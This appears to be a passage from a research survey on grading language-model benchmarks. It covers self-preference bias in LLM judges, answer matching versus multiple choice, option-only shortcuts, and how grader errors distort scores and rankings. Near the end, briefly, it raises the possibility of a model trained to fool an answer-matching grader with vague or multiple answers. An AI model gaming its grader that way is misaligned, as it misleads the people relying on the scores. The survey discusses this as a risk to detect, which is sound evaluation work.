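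*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a control for measuring whether judges favour their own answers. The researchers take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replace that answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and measure how often the judge votes for the substitute. If it votes for the substitute as often as for its own answer, its votes reflect uncertainty about the question rather than self-preference. The researchers found that this uncertainty distorts published measurements of self-preference.

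In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first excluded judges that could not tell a good answer from a clearly worse one. Two strong models scored 2,000 answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated answers whose scores were within 0.25 of each other as equal in quality. They then compared these answers, subtracting a baseline for general style preferences. Among the remaining judges, more capable models were no fairer, and some were more biased. This contradicts the conclusion about size in *Beyond the Surface* and is more convincing, because the incompetent judges had been excluded and can't have produced the result. However, the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so some pairs were probably not equal in quality.

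### Grading one answer at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of answer matching. Its judges see a single output and decide whether it meets a fixed criterion. On two benchmarks, a program can determine the right verdict. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests that code either passes or fails. The researchers divide a judge's false acceptance rate on its own outputs by its average false acceptance rate on outputs from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows the ratio for six of the twelve judges on these two benchmarks and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

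| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code compares two small error rates, which could be as low as 4% and 0.2%. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its failed programs may contain subtler mistakes that are harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's could have been anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53.

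HealthBench has no program to check the verdicts, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 favoured its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for its overall strictness. Self-preference was weaker on criteria about accuracy than on those about communication, which is encouraging for grading factual answers.

The same study also tested the two explanations. At the lowest perplexity level, where all the outputs were familiar to the judge, the ratio on code was still 1.48, so familiarity cannot be the whole cause. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified an output as its own and 0.72 when it did not.

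Ansari and colleagues' medical study suggests that judges favour their own answers without deliberately recognising them. They compare the rank that a judge gives its own answer with the average rank that the seven other judges give it, which cancels out the answer's quality. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a subset of 200 questions, the average gap was 1.24 places when judges weren't told who had written each answer, and slightly smaller, at 1.15 places, when they were.

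The size of the gap is hard to compare between judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but they already ranked those answers second on average, so the gap could not have exceeded about one place. The result also depends on whether judges rank or score the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did, yet when it scored the same answers from 0 to 5, it gave them 0.75 points less than the others did. It is probably a strict scorer in general, so it can rank its own answers near the top without giving them high marks. The researchers had not finished a review by physicians, so these figures compare the judges only with each other.

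### Whether this carries over to answer matching

Chandak and colleagues saw no evidence of self-preference in the three models they used for answer matching: DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 4B. The rankings of the tested models also stayed much the same whichever of the three did the grading. The stable rankings are reassuring but indirect evidence, since a judge that raised its own score by a point or two might not change any model's rank.

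The formula behind the DBG score suggests why the effect should be small. A judge with a bias b of 0.4 toward its own answers would pick its own 60% of the time, instead of 50%, when two answers are equally good. If δ measures how well a candidate agrees with the reference, and a clear mismatch has a δ of −4, the same bias raises the judge's chance of accepting that mismatch only from 1.8% to 2.7%. Pombal and colleagues' ratio would then be about 1.5, but the model's score would rise by less than a point. More generally, a judge that errs on 3% of a model's answers cannot move that model's score by more than three points, whatever the reason for its errors.

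Borderline answers leave more room for bias. If the reference is a full date and the candidate is "1961", a judge that would have answered with only the year might be more likely to accept it. A written rule about how much detail is required would leave less room for this bias.

A more troubling possibility is that the judge and the model under test share a factual error. Suppose both learned the same wrong birth year for a painter from similar training text. If the judge relies on that year instead of the reference answer, it will accept the model's wrong answer and reject correct answers from other models. This would look like self-preference, but style would not be the cause.

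Two separate findings suggest, but do not directly show, that such cases affect scores. First, the swapped-reference experiments found that some judges override a reference that contradicts their training. Second, judges share mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' study, all twelve models failed the same handful of IFEval criteria, which gave the judges 60 failures to assess. On these, the largest judges from the five model families agreed with each other more than chance would predict (a Krippendorff's α of 0.31). Since the right verdict was always "failed", that agreement could only come from passing the same failures. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same problem in panels that check facts without a reference. When the judges tend to miss the same false claims, it treats unanimous acceptance as weak evidence and sends those cases to be checked against sources.

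The control experiment in *Judging Against the Reference* comes closest to directly testing whether errors shared by the judge and the graded model distort grading. Judges followed a reference that contradicted their own answer about as well as one that matched it. Shared errors therefore probably do little damage on ordinary questions, but they could do more on popular misconceptions, which models may have learned more firmly.

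Graders can also be exploited by answers written to please them, and Chandak and colleagues did not test how well answer matching resists this.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The most common remedy for self-preference is to use several judges from different companies. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from separate families was less biased towards related models than a single large judge, and cost less than a seventh as much. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a vote among judges from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families.

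Asking the same judge several times adds little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation between the errors of jurors based on the same model at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Five votes whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent votes, which is 1.04 when ρ is 0.95 and 1.34 when it is 0.68. Juries that mixed models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

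Removing differences in style reduces self-preference in pairwise tests. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style. The DBG score, a measure of self-preference, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Yang and colleagues instead told judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, before reaching an overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

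Reasoning makes model judges less likely to favour padded answers, but apparently not less likely to favour their own. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction in self-preference when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 32B had a DBG score, a measure of self-preference, of 2.6 points, while two reasoning models built on it scored 4.8 and 0.6.

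Soumik combined three techniques: a list of criteria, step-by-step reasoning, and a second run with the answers in reverse order. Together they raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. These gains are in overall agreement, so they don't show how much of the models' preference for length or markdown remained.

For short factual answers, a simpler remedy is to have a program extract the final answer and pass only that to the judge, as in Chandak and colleagues' method. This removes the padding and formatting, along with most of the hedges and traces of the model's style. A researcher who needs the whole reply, for instance to tell a hedged answer from a refusal, can state in the judge's prompt that doubt alone does not make an answer wrong. To check for self-preference, the researcher can have people identify a few hundred wrong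 answers, then see whether the judge accepts those from its own model family more often than those from other families.

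## Whether answer matching should replace multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade because the grader only has to check which option the model picked. Chandak and colleagues think this convenience doesn't justify the format, because picking an option is easier than producing an answer and is rarely what people use language models for. They would hide the options, let the model answer freely, and have a second model, the matcher, compare that answer with the correct option.

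### The case for multiple choice

Free answers can be hard to grade even when they are numbers. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied replies to the school maths problems in GSM8K, which a program grades by searching for a number in a required format. The program could not read an answer like "She sold six clips in total", and such failures made up a noticeable share of the answers it marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a multiple-choice version, GSM-MC, with wrong options taken from the mistakes of 60 open models. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word, so every model gave a valid answer without having to write anything. Testing one 32-billion-parameter model took 13 minutes, down from 7 hours.

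Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the number of options. A model's score typically varied by only about one point across ten four-option versions with different wrong options in different orders. But the wrong options had to be realistic. When they were random nearby numbers instead of real mistakes, the average correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the models ranged from 60 million to 72 billion parameters and almost any test would put them in roughly the right order. A model that has to name a letter immediately also can't work through the problem, so GSM-MC measures something narrower than GSM8K. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine models' answers to identical questions in the two formats and found a relatively low correlation (*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting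 the abilities of LLMs?*). Both findings can be true, because a test can rank models roughly correctly and still give the wrong result on many individual questions.

A second argument for multiple choice is that its scores don't depend on a judge. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can spot inconsistencies in scientific papers, tried grading free answers from eight models. Different judges gave the same answers different scores and rankings, and tended to favour models from their own family. The benchmark kept multiple choice, which gives the same score every time and doesn't rely on another company's model.

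In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) consider multiple choice suitable for testing reading comprehension and the ability to recognise objective facts, but unsuitable for writing, coding and questions of opinion. They also think researchers overuse it. Multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, while at most 7.2% of the queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare anything. They want researchers to ask models for short answers without options more often.

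Even so, they don't want to abandon multiple choice. Grading by people or model judges is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game, and they think methods from education could repair many existing tests. One such method is to subtract points for wrong answers, as in the alternative scoring that Wei and colleagues suggest for SimpleQA. On a four-option test, subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer reduces the expected score from blind guessing to zero.

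### Finding the option a model chose

Grading by letter is simple only if the grader can tell which letter the model chose. A model that reasons before answering may end with "The most probable answer may be C", or give the text of an option without its letter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) asked four people to identify the chosen option in 1,000 replies from eight small models, then measured how well three automatic methods agreed with those people. One method searched the text with fixed patterns, another took the letter with the highest probability as the next word, and the third used xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's κ for four kinds of prompt.

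| Method | No required format | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Letter probabilities | 0.75 | – | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| xFinder (8B) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All the methods do well when the prompt requires a fixed format, but worse when the model may write freely. These errors can change a study's conclusions. On a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the models' average accuracy measured with the search patterns was 57.7% with the required format and 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning seemed not to help. With xFinder, the figures were 58.0% and 60.3%. The patterns had found no answer in about 8% of the replies with reasoning.

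Larger errors occur in published scoring programs. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran a model on a video benchmark whose official program accepts only a bare letter. The model put its letter in brackets in 562 of 868 replies, so the program gave it 17.3%. A more tolerant program gave the same replies 50.8%.

Some replies are ambiguous even to a human reader. A model may argue for C and then write "Answer: A", or write "C. bank" when "bank" is option B. These problems are much smaller than those of grading free text, and a better extraction program can fix most of them. But they weaken the claim that grading multiple choice requires no judgment, especially now that most models reason before they answer.

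### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues' first objection to multiple choice is that a program can often pick the right option without knowing what the question is. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. For training they used a benchmark's own training questions, or half of its test questions if it had none, and they measured accuracy on questions the model had not seen. The last column below rescales accuracy a on a test with k options to

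(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |

MMMU-Pro asks about images, which the classifier didn't see either.

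Some of the clues are easy to spot. In a biology question about which components of a eukaryotic cell are missing from bacteria, the correct option lists six, while most of the others list three. In a physics question about entropy, nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is just "0".

Attempts to remove such clues have had little success. A model could do well on the original TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out, so the second version has only one wrong option per question, yet the classifier still scored 83% on it. The classifier scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset chosen to have fewer shortcuts. MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by a model are easier to tell from correct ones written by people.

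An ordinary model may not use the patterns that a trained classifier finds. Before training, Qwen 3 4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave the options alone to 27 models without training them for the task. On the rescaled measure, nearly all the models that don't reason before answering did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, whereas the trained classifier did better on MMLU-Pro. A model taking the test for the first time probably can't detect much of what the classifier learned about MMLU-Pro, but a developer who trains a model on similar questions could teach it the same patterns, perhaps unintentionally.

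Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, reply that a model's success without the question doesn't always mean the test is flawed. They gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then picked the right option, and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one.

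Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of these questions in training. But the finding still changes what the classifier results mean, because a model that can reconstruct a science question from four options and then answer it evidently knows some science. Balepur and colleagues recommend reading the explanations to find faulty questions and rewriting them. In one question about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the right answer.

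### Why choosing is easier than producing

Choosing an answer would still be easier than producing one even if every clue of this kind were removed. Chandak and colleagues compare tasks by whether the ability to do one is enough to do another. A model that can verify answers can also choose, by checking each option in turn. But a model that can choose can't necessarily verify, because it can rely on one of the options being right and may know only that the others are worse.

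Suppose the question is when Barack Obama was born and the options are 1861, 1921, 1961 and 1991. Anyone who knows roughly when he was president can pick 1961 without knowing his birth year. Now suppose a model can produce the answers to half the questions on a four-option test and can rule out two wrong options on each of the rest. If it guesses between the remaining two, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, on average.

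Options can also correct a mistake, because a model whose calculation is slightly wrong will sometimes get the correct answer by choosing the closest option. Raman and colleagues saw models choose the closest option in about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The choice can also be wrong, as when Gemma 3 27B calculated an entropy change of 2.88 J/K, didn't find that value among the options, and chose 3.2 J/K as the closest.

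Together, such advantages can raise scores considerably. Chandak and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered multiple-choice versions of MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH. Without the options, models four times as large scored only about 60%.

### Agreement on maths problems

Chandak and colleagues first tested the alternatives on maths, where a rule-based checker can decide whether a free-form answer is right. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer the hardest MATH problems and measured how well each evaluation method agreed with the checker's results. The multiple-choice options came from a version of MATH that Zhang and colleagues had built the same way as GSM-MC.

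| Method of evaluation | π with the checker |
|---|---|
| Model's most probable option, given only the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Reference-free judge (DeepSeek V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen 3 1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V3) | 0.98 |

When the model judged each option separately and got credit only if every verdict was right, its overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. The two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved, and these disagreements mostly cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

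The result for option probabilities may reflect the use of maths questions more than the method itself. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring each option by its probability works well when the answer naturally continues the text, while picking a letter works better when the model has to compare the options. The probability method also doesn't let the model work through a problem, which is a serious handicap on competition maths.

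The comparison between multiple choice and answer matching is less fair than it looks in the table. The matcher and the checker graded the same free answer, but the multiple-choice figure compares that answer with a different response, which the model gave after seeing the options. π would stay below 1 even if the chosen letter were always read correctly, because the model will solve some problems in one format and not in the other.

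A made-up case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers 52 of 100 problems correctly without options, and answers those 52 and 28 others correctly with options. The two results agree on 72 problems. The chance term is 0.66² + 0.34², or about 0.55, so π is only 0.38, even though there are no grading errors. In 85% of the real disagreements, the model had likewise picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer.

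A π of 0.26 therefore measures how poorly multiple-choice results predict free answers, not how often the grader errs. Two sets of free answers from the same model would not agree perfectly either, so the researchers could have had the model answer every problem freely a second time to show how much of the gap comes from the options. The low figure still matters to anyone who uses a multiple-choice score to estimate what a model can produce, but not to someone who only wants to know how often the model picks the right option. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice measures that reliably. They also note that even Llama 2 7B, a weak judge from 2023, agreed with human graders about as well as multiple choice did, but they don't think this was a reason to switch to answer matching then.

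### Agreement with human graders

The researchers needed people to grade answers given in words, for which they used questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?"), so DeepSeek V3 first rated the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions on whether a model could answer them without options. The researchers drew 800 questions, balanced by subject, from the about 5,500 that passed, and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 32B. The same four models answered every GPQA-Diamond question.

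Two of the researchers independently graded the answers, using web searches and calculators. The comparison used only questions that both rated as specific enough and having a unique answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA. On these questions, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and even small Qwen 3 models came close. Agreement with the human graders was clearly lower for judges without a reference answer and lowest for multiple choice.

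The two graders were not experts in every subject, so they compared each answer with the reference. Their agreement with the matchers is good evidence that the matchers can compare answers, but not that the accepted answers are true. Multiple choice has the same weakness because it uses the same answer key. Piercy and colleagues corrected 20.5% of the answer keys in LVBench, a video benchmark, after having people check them.

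Filtering the questions limits the result more. DeepSeek V3 first removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, and human ratings then removed 38% of the sample. Law, history and psychology lost many of their questions because their answers are less often a single number or term than answers in the sciences. The near-human agreement therefore applies only to questions that suit answer matching.

### Scores, rankings and cost

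On the filtered GPQA questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without options, and the best model tested scored about 60%. Chandak and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that seem too easy can become useful again if researchers hide the options. The models tested were from 2025, so today's best would presumably score higher, but hiding the options should still make the test harder for them.

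The models' ranking changed too. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs dropped several places, while GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. The researchers suggest that companies tune these three for chat, where users don't provide answer options. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 32B fell considerably on the full MMLU-Pro but not on the filtered questions. The full set includes many questions that have no definite answer without options, so the filtered ranking is more believable, though it mostly reflects ability in the sciences.

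Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost no more than by multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 was the matcher, and less when Llama 4 Scout was, even though answer matching needs a second model. The models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer in the list, and then tried again or went through the options one by one. The matcher's comparisons were short and added little to the cost.

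This holds only if the models are allowed to reason in both formats. Zhang and colleagues' 13-minute test, which reads off the probabilities of four letters, takes far less compute than any method that has a model write out an answer, but it can't test a model that needs to reason first.

### Showing the options late

Other researchers have tried to keep the exact grading of multiple choice while limiting what the options give away. Raman and colleagues tested the 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the options appeared. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher if they saw the options before reasoning than if they had to answer without any. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers calculate

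E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_free × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with options, A_free is accuracy without them and k is the number of options. A model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without has an E of 0.65 − 0.45, or 0.20. They take this as the share of answers that the model owes to the options beyond what guessing would give it.

A program graded the free answers by strict rules, so part of the gap could come from correct answers it rejected. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out questions whose reference answers the program couldn't read.

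Their main finding is more favourable to multiple choice than Chandak and colleagues' results. When a model reasoned before seeing the options and then only named a letter, its score remained a good guide to its free-answer performance. They recommend this order, along with questions that make sense on their own. The method works less well for models that always reason before replying, because these can start reasoning about the options once they see them.

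Piercy and colleagues tried something similar with systems that answer questions about a video by searching it in several steps. Each system first searched the video without seeing any options. In one condition, it saw the options at the last step and had to choose one. In another, a separate model matched the system's free answer to the closest option. Two judges also compared the free answer with the text of the correct option. The table gives the percentage correct for one system, Gaia, on four benchmarks.

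| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options at the last step | Closest option to free answer | Free answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Free answer, GPT-5.4 mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 70.9 |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 35.6 |

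When systems searched without the options and saw them only at the last step, their scores stayed within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice across three systems and six benchmarks. The options therefore help mainly when the system picks its answer, rather than during its search.

The free-answer scores are much lower, but on EgoSchema that probably reflects the judges' standards more than the system's ability. Both judges rejected most of the system's free answers, yet a model that saw only those answers and the options picked the correct option in nearly three quarters of cases. EgoSchema asks for general descriptions of what a person is doing, and two accurate descriptions can differ in many details. On Video-MME v2, matching the free answers to the options closed much less of the gap between the two scores, so the options seem to have helped the system find answers it could not have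 given without them.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Changing the judge moved the score for the same answers by up to 11.9 points, while rerunning the same judge moved it by at most 0.65. Chandak and colleagues' results therefore may not hold for long, descriptive answers, even with newer judges.

A system that sees the options only at the last step can still use the clues in them. Without any video, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept about half of its multiple-choice accuracy on average across the six benchmarks.

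### Making the options harder to eliminate

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, suggest a way to keep exact grading and make elimination harder. They take several questions about the same passage or topic, put all their options into one list, and ask the model to assign an option to each question. An option that is obviously wrong for one question is now a plausible answer to another. For N questions and a list of M options, the chance of guessing the whole group correctly is

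(M − N)! / M!

With five four-option questions, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ordinary multiple choice.

A model that recognises the right answer should lose no accuracy if no other option in the list answers the question. The researchers call the drop in accuracy the elimination credit, meaning the part of the score the model earned by ruling out the original wrong options. The table gives accuracy for five of their eleven text models.

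| Model | MMLU-Pro, ordinary | MMLU-Pro, pooled | GPQA, ordinary | GPQA, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.776 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.566 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.765 | 0.687 | 0.655 | 0.508 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.725 | 0.518 | 0.511 | 0.376 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.426 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 0.234 |

The longer prompt doesn't seem to cause the drop. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, keeping the list just as long, every text model scored at least as well on a reading test as it did with ordinary multiple choice. Weaker models' scores generally dropped more than the strongest model's, so ordinary multiple choice makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. Ordinary multiple choice still ranked the text models in nearly the same order as pooling did, with a rank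 correlation of 0.96 on MMLU-Pro and 0.94 on GPQA. The correlations were lower on image and video benchmarks, between 0.65 and 0.82.

One difference between the formats remains under pooling, because the model is still shown the right answer and only has to recognise it. That would explain why the strongest model lost only about one point on MMLU-Pro and seven on GPQA, whereas Chandak and colleagues saw drops of over 20 points when they removed the options. The models and prompts were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Pooling is a good way to get more use out of an existing test without relying on a judge, but it can't show whether a model could have produced the answer.

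Options can also make a question harder. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, asks the same questions with and without options. In 19% of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. The comparison excludes another 39% of the free answers, which were partly right. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options. So although a multiple-choice score is usually too high, it is not a strict upper limit on what a model can produce.

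### Converting existing benchmarks

Researchers who want to switch to answer matching can reuse their multiple-choice questions, with the correct option as the reference answer. The simplest method is to drop the questions that can't be answered without their options. Raman and colleagues removed those containing phrases like "which of the following" and those that did not end in a full stop or a question mark, which left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Rules like these are quick to apply, but they miss questions with many right answers, such as "Name a cause of the First World War." Chandak and colleagues used human ratings, which catch such cases but take much longer.

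The alternative is to rewrite the questions. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, used a language model to turn 1,050 multiple-choice items into open questions. The model was told not to list the options or hint at the answer, and to write questions with a definite answer that both the correct option and the source passage support. If an item had several correct options, the new question states how many points the answer must include, which makes clear when an answer is complete. Rewriting can keep questions in subjects like law and history, most of which a filter would remove. But a rewritten question may be harder or easier than the original, so the options may not be the only cause of a difference between the two scores.

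Benchmarks from 2026 vary in format. Several test facts with free answers and a judge, as *AA-Omniscience* and *SimpleQA Verified* did in 2025. *IndustrialKnowEval* and *LongAudioSpan* use both formats. Multiple choice is still standard for video, as Piercy and colleagues observe, partly because complex open questions are expensive to write. Later researchers describe the evidence for free answers more cautiously than Chandak and colleagues do. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports only that such methods sometimes agree better with human judgement.

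Answer matching should replace multiple choice as the main score for questions with one short answer, because a matcher can grade the answer about as well as a person can, and a free answer is better evidence that the model knows it. If the answer is a long description, the choice of judge can matter more than the difference between two models, so multiple choice with late options is safer until judges agree more often.

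Chandak and colleagues see a reason to keep publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the answer-matching score, even for short answers. A model trained to fool the matcher, for example by giving vague answers or several answers at once, would not score higher on multiple choice as a result. If a model scored unusually high on answer matching but not on multiple choice, that would be a reason to read its replies.

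## What grading errors do to scores, rankings and confidence

A benchmark score depends on the grader's mistakes as well as on the model's accuracy. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers add ps to the score and wrong answers add (1 − p)f, so the measured score is

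q = ps + (1 − p)f

In Feng and colleagues' pilot, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly. Exact match accepted 58% of those correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so the model scored 48%. Under containment, the same answers scored 70%.

A grader that also accepts wrong answers can err in either direction, as Thakur and colleagues' model of a lenient judge showed. Its measured score equals the true one when

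p = f / (1 − s + f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). Its errors cancel when the true accuracy is 0.75. Out of every 100 answers, the judge then rejects 7.5 correct ones and accepts 7.5 wrong ones, so the score is right even though 15 verdicts are wrong. A grader whose totals match the human totals may still be a poor grader of individual answers.

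### When a ranking survives

If s and f are the same for two models, grading errors multiply the gap between their scores by s − f, and the better model still scores higher as long as s is greater than f. But the smaller gap is harder to detect. At the pilot's rates, exact match reduces a five-point lead to 2.9 points. It also lowers scores from about 82% to about 48%, where they vary more from sample to sample. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, a researcher would need about five times as many questions to detect the lead as reliably as with perfect grading.

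Rankings can flip when s differs between models. Suppose a terse model is right 75% of the time and exact match accepts 95% of its correct answers, while a wordy model is right 80% of the time and exact match accepts 60%. With f at zero, the terse model scores 71% and the wordy one 48%. The better model keeps its lead only if

s_better / s_other > p_other / p_better

Here the right-hand side is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94, so exact match would have to accept at least 89% of the wordy model's correct answers. If the terse model were right only 40% of the time, 48% would be enough.

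This condition explains why crude rules rank models well in some studies and badly in others. If a string rule accepts few wrong answers, dividing a model's score under the rule by its human score gives a rough estimate of s. For containment in Thakur and colleagues' study, the estimate is 0.77 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.81 for the base version of Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo kept its lead because the ratio of the two rates, 0.94, was just above the 0.92 it needed. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, exact match accepted roughly 18% of the correct answers from InstructGPT without examples and 69% of those from FiD-KD. The two systems were less than two points apart in the human labels, so InstructGPT could not keep its place under exact match. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found rank shifts with search patterns because the patterns rejected far more correct answers from some models than from others.

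Even a single model's correct answers can receive more or less credit depending on the prompt. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on questions about long conversations with three answering prompts. Its average token F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The researchers attribute the whole difference to wordiness. A new system that used the terse prompt could therefore score 34 points higher than an old one that used the lowest-scoring prompt, even if its answers were no more accurate.

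An accurate grader can reverse the order of two models only when their scores are close. If it mislabels at most 3% of each model's answers, it can't reverse a gap of more than six points. That may be why switching matchers barely changed Chandak and colleagues' rankings, though the small Qwen 3 4B differed from DeepSeek V3 slightly more than Llama 4 Scout did.

A high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the error rates are equal. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes a grader's net error on one group of answers as

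b = (1 − p)f − p(1 − s)

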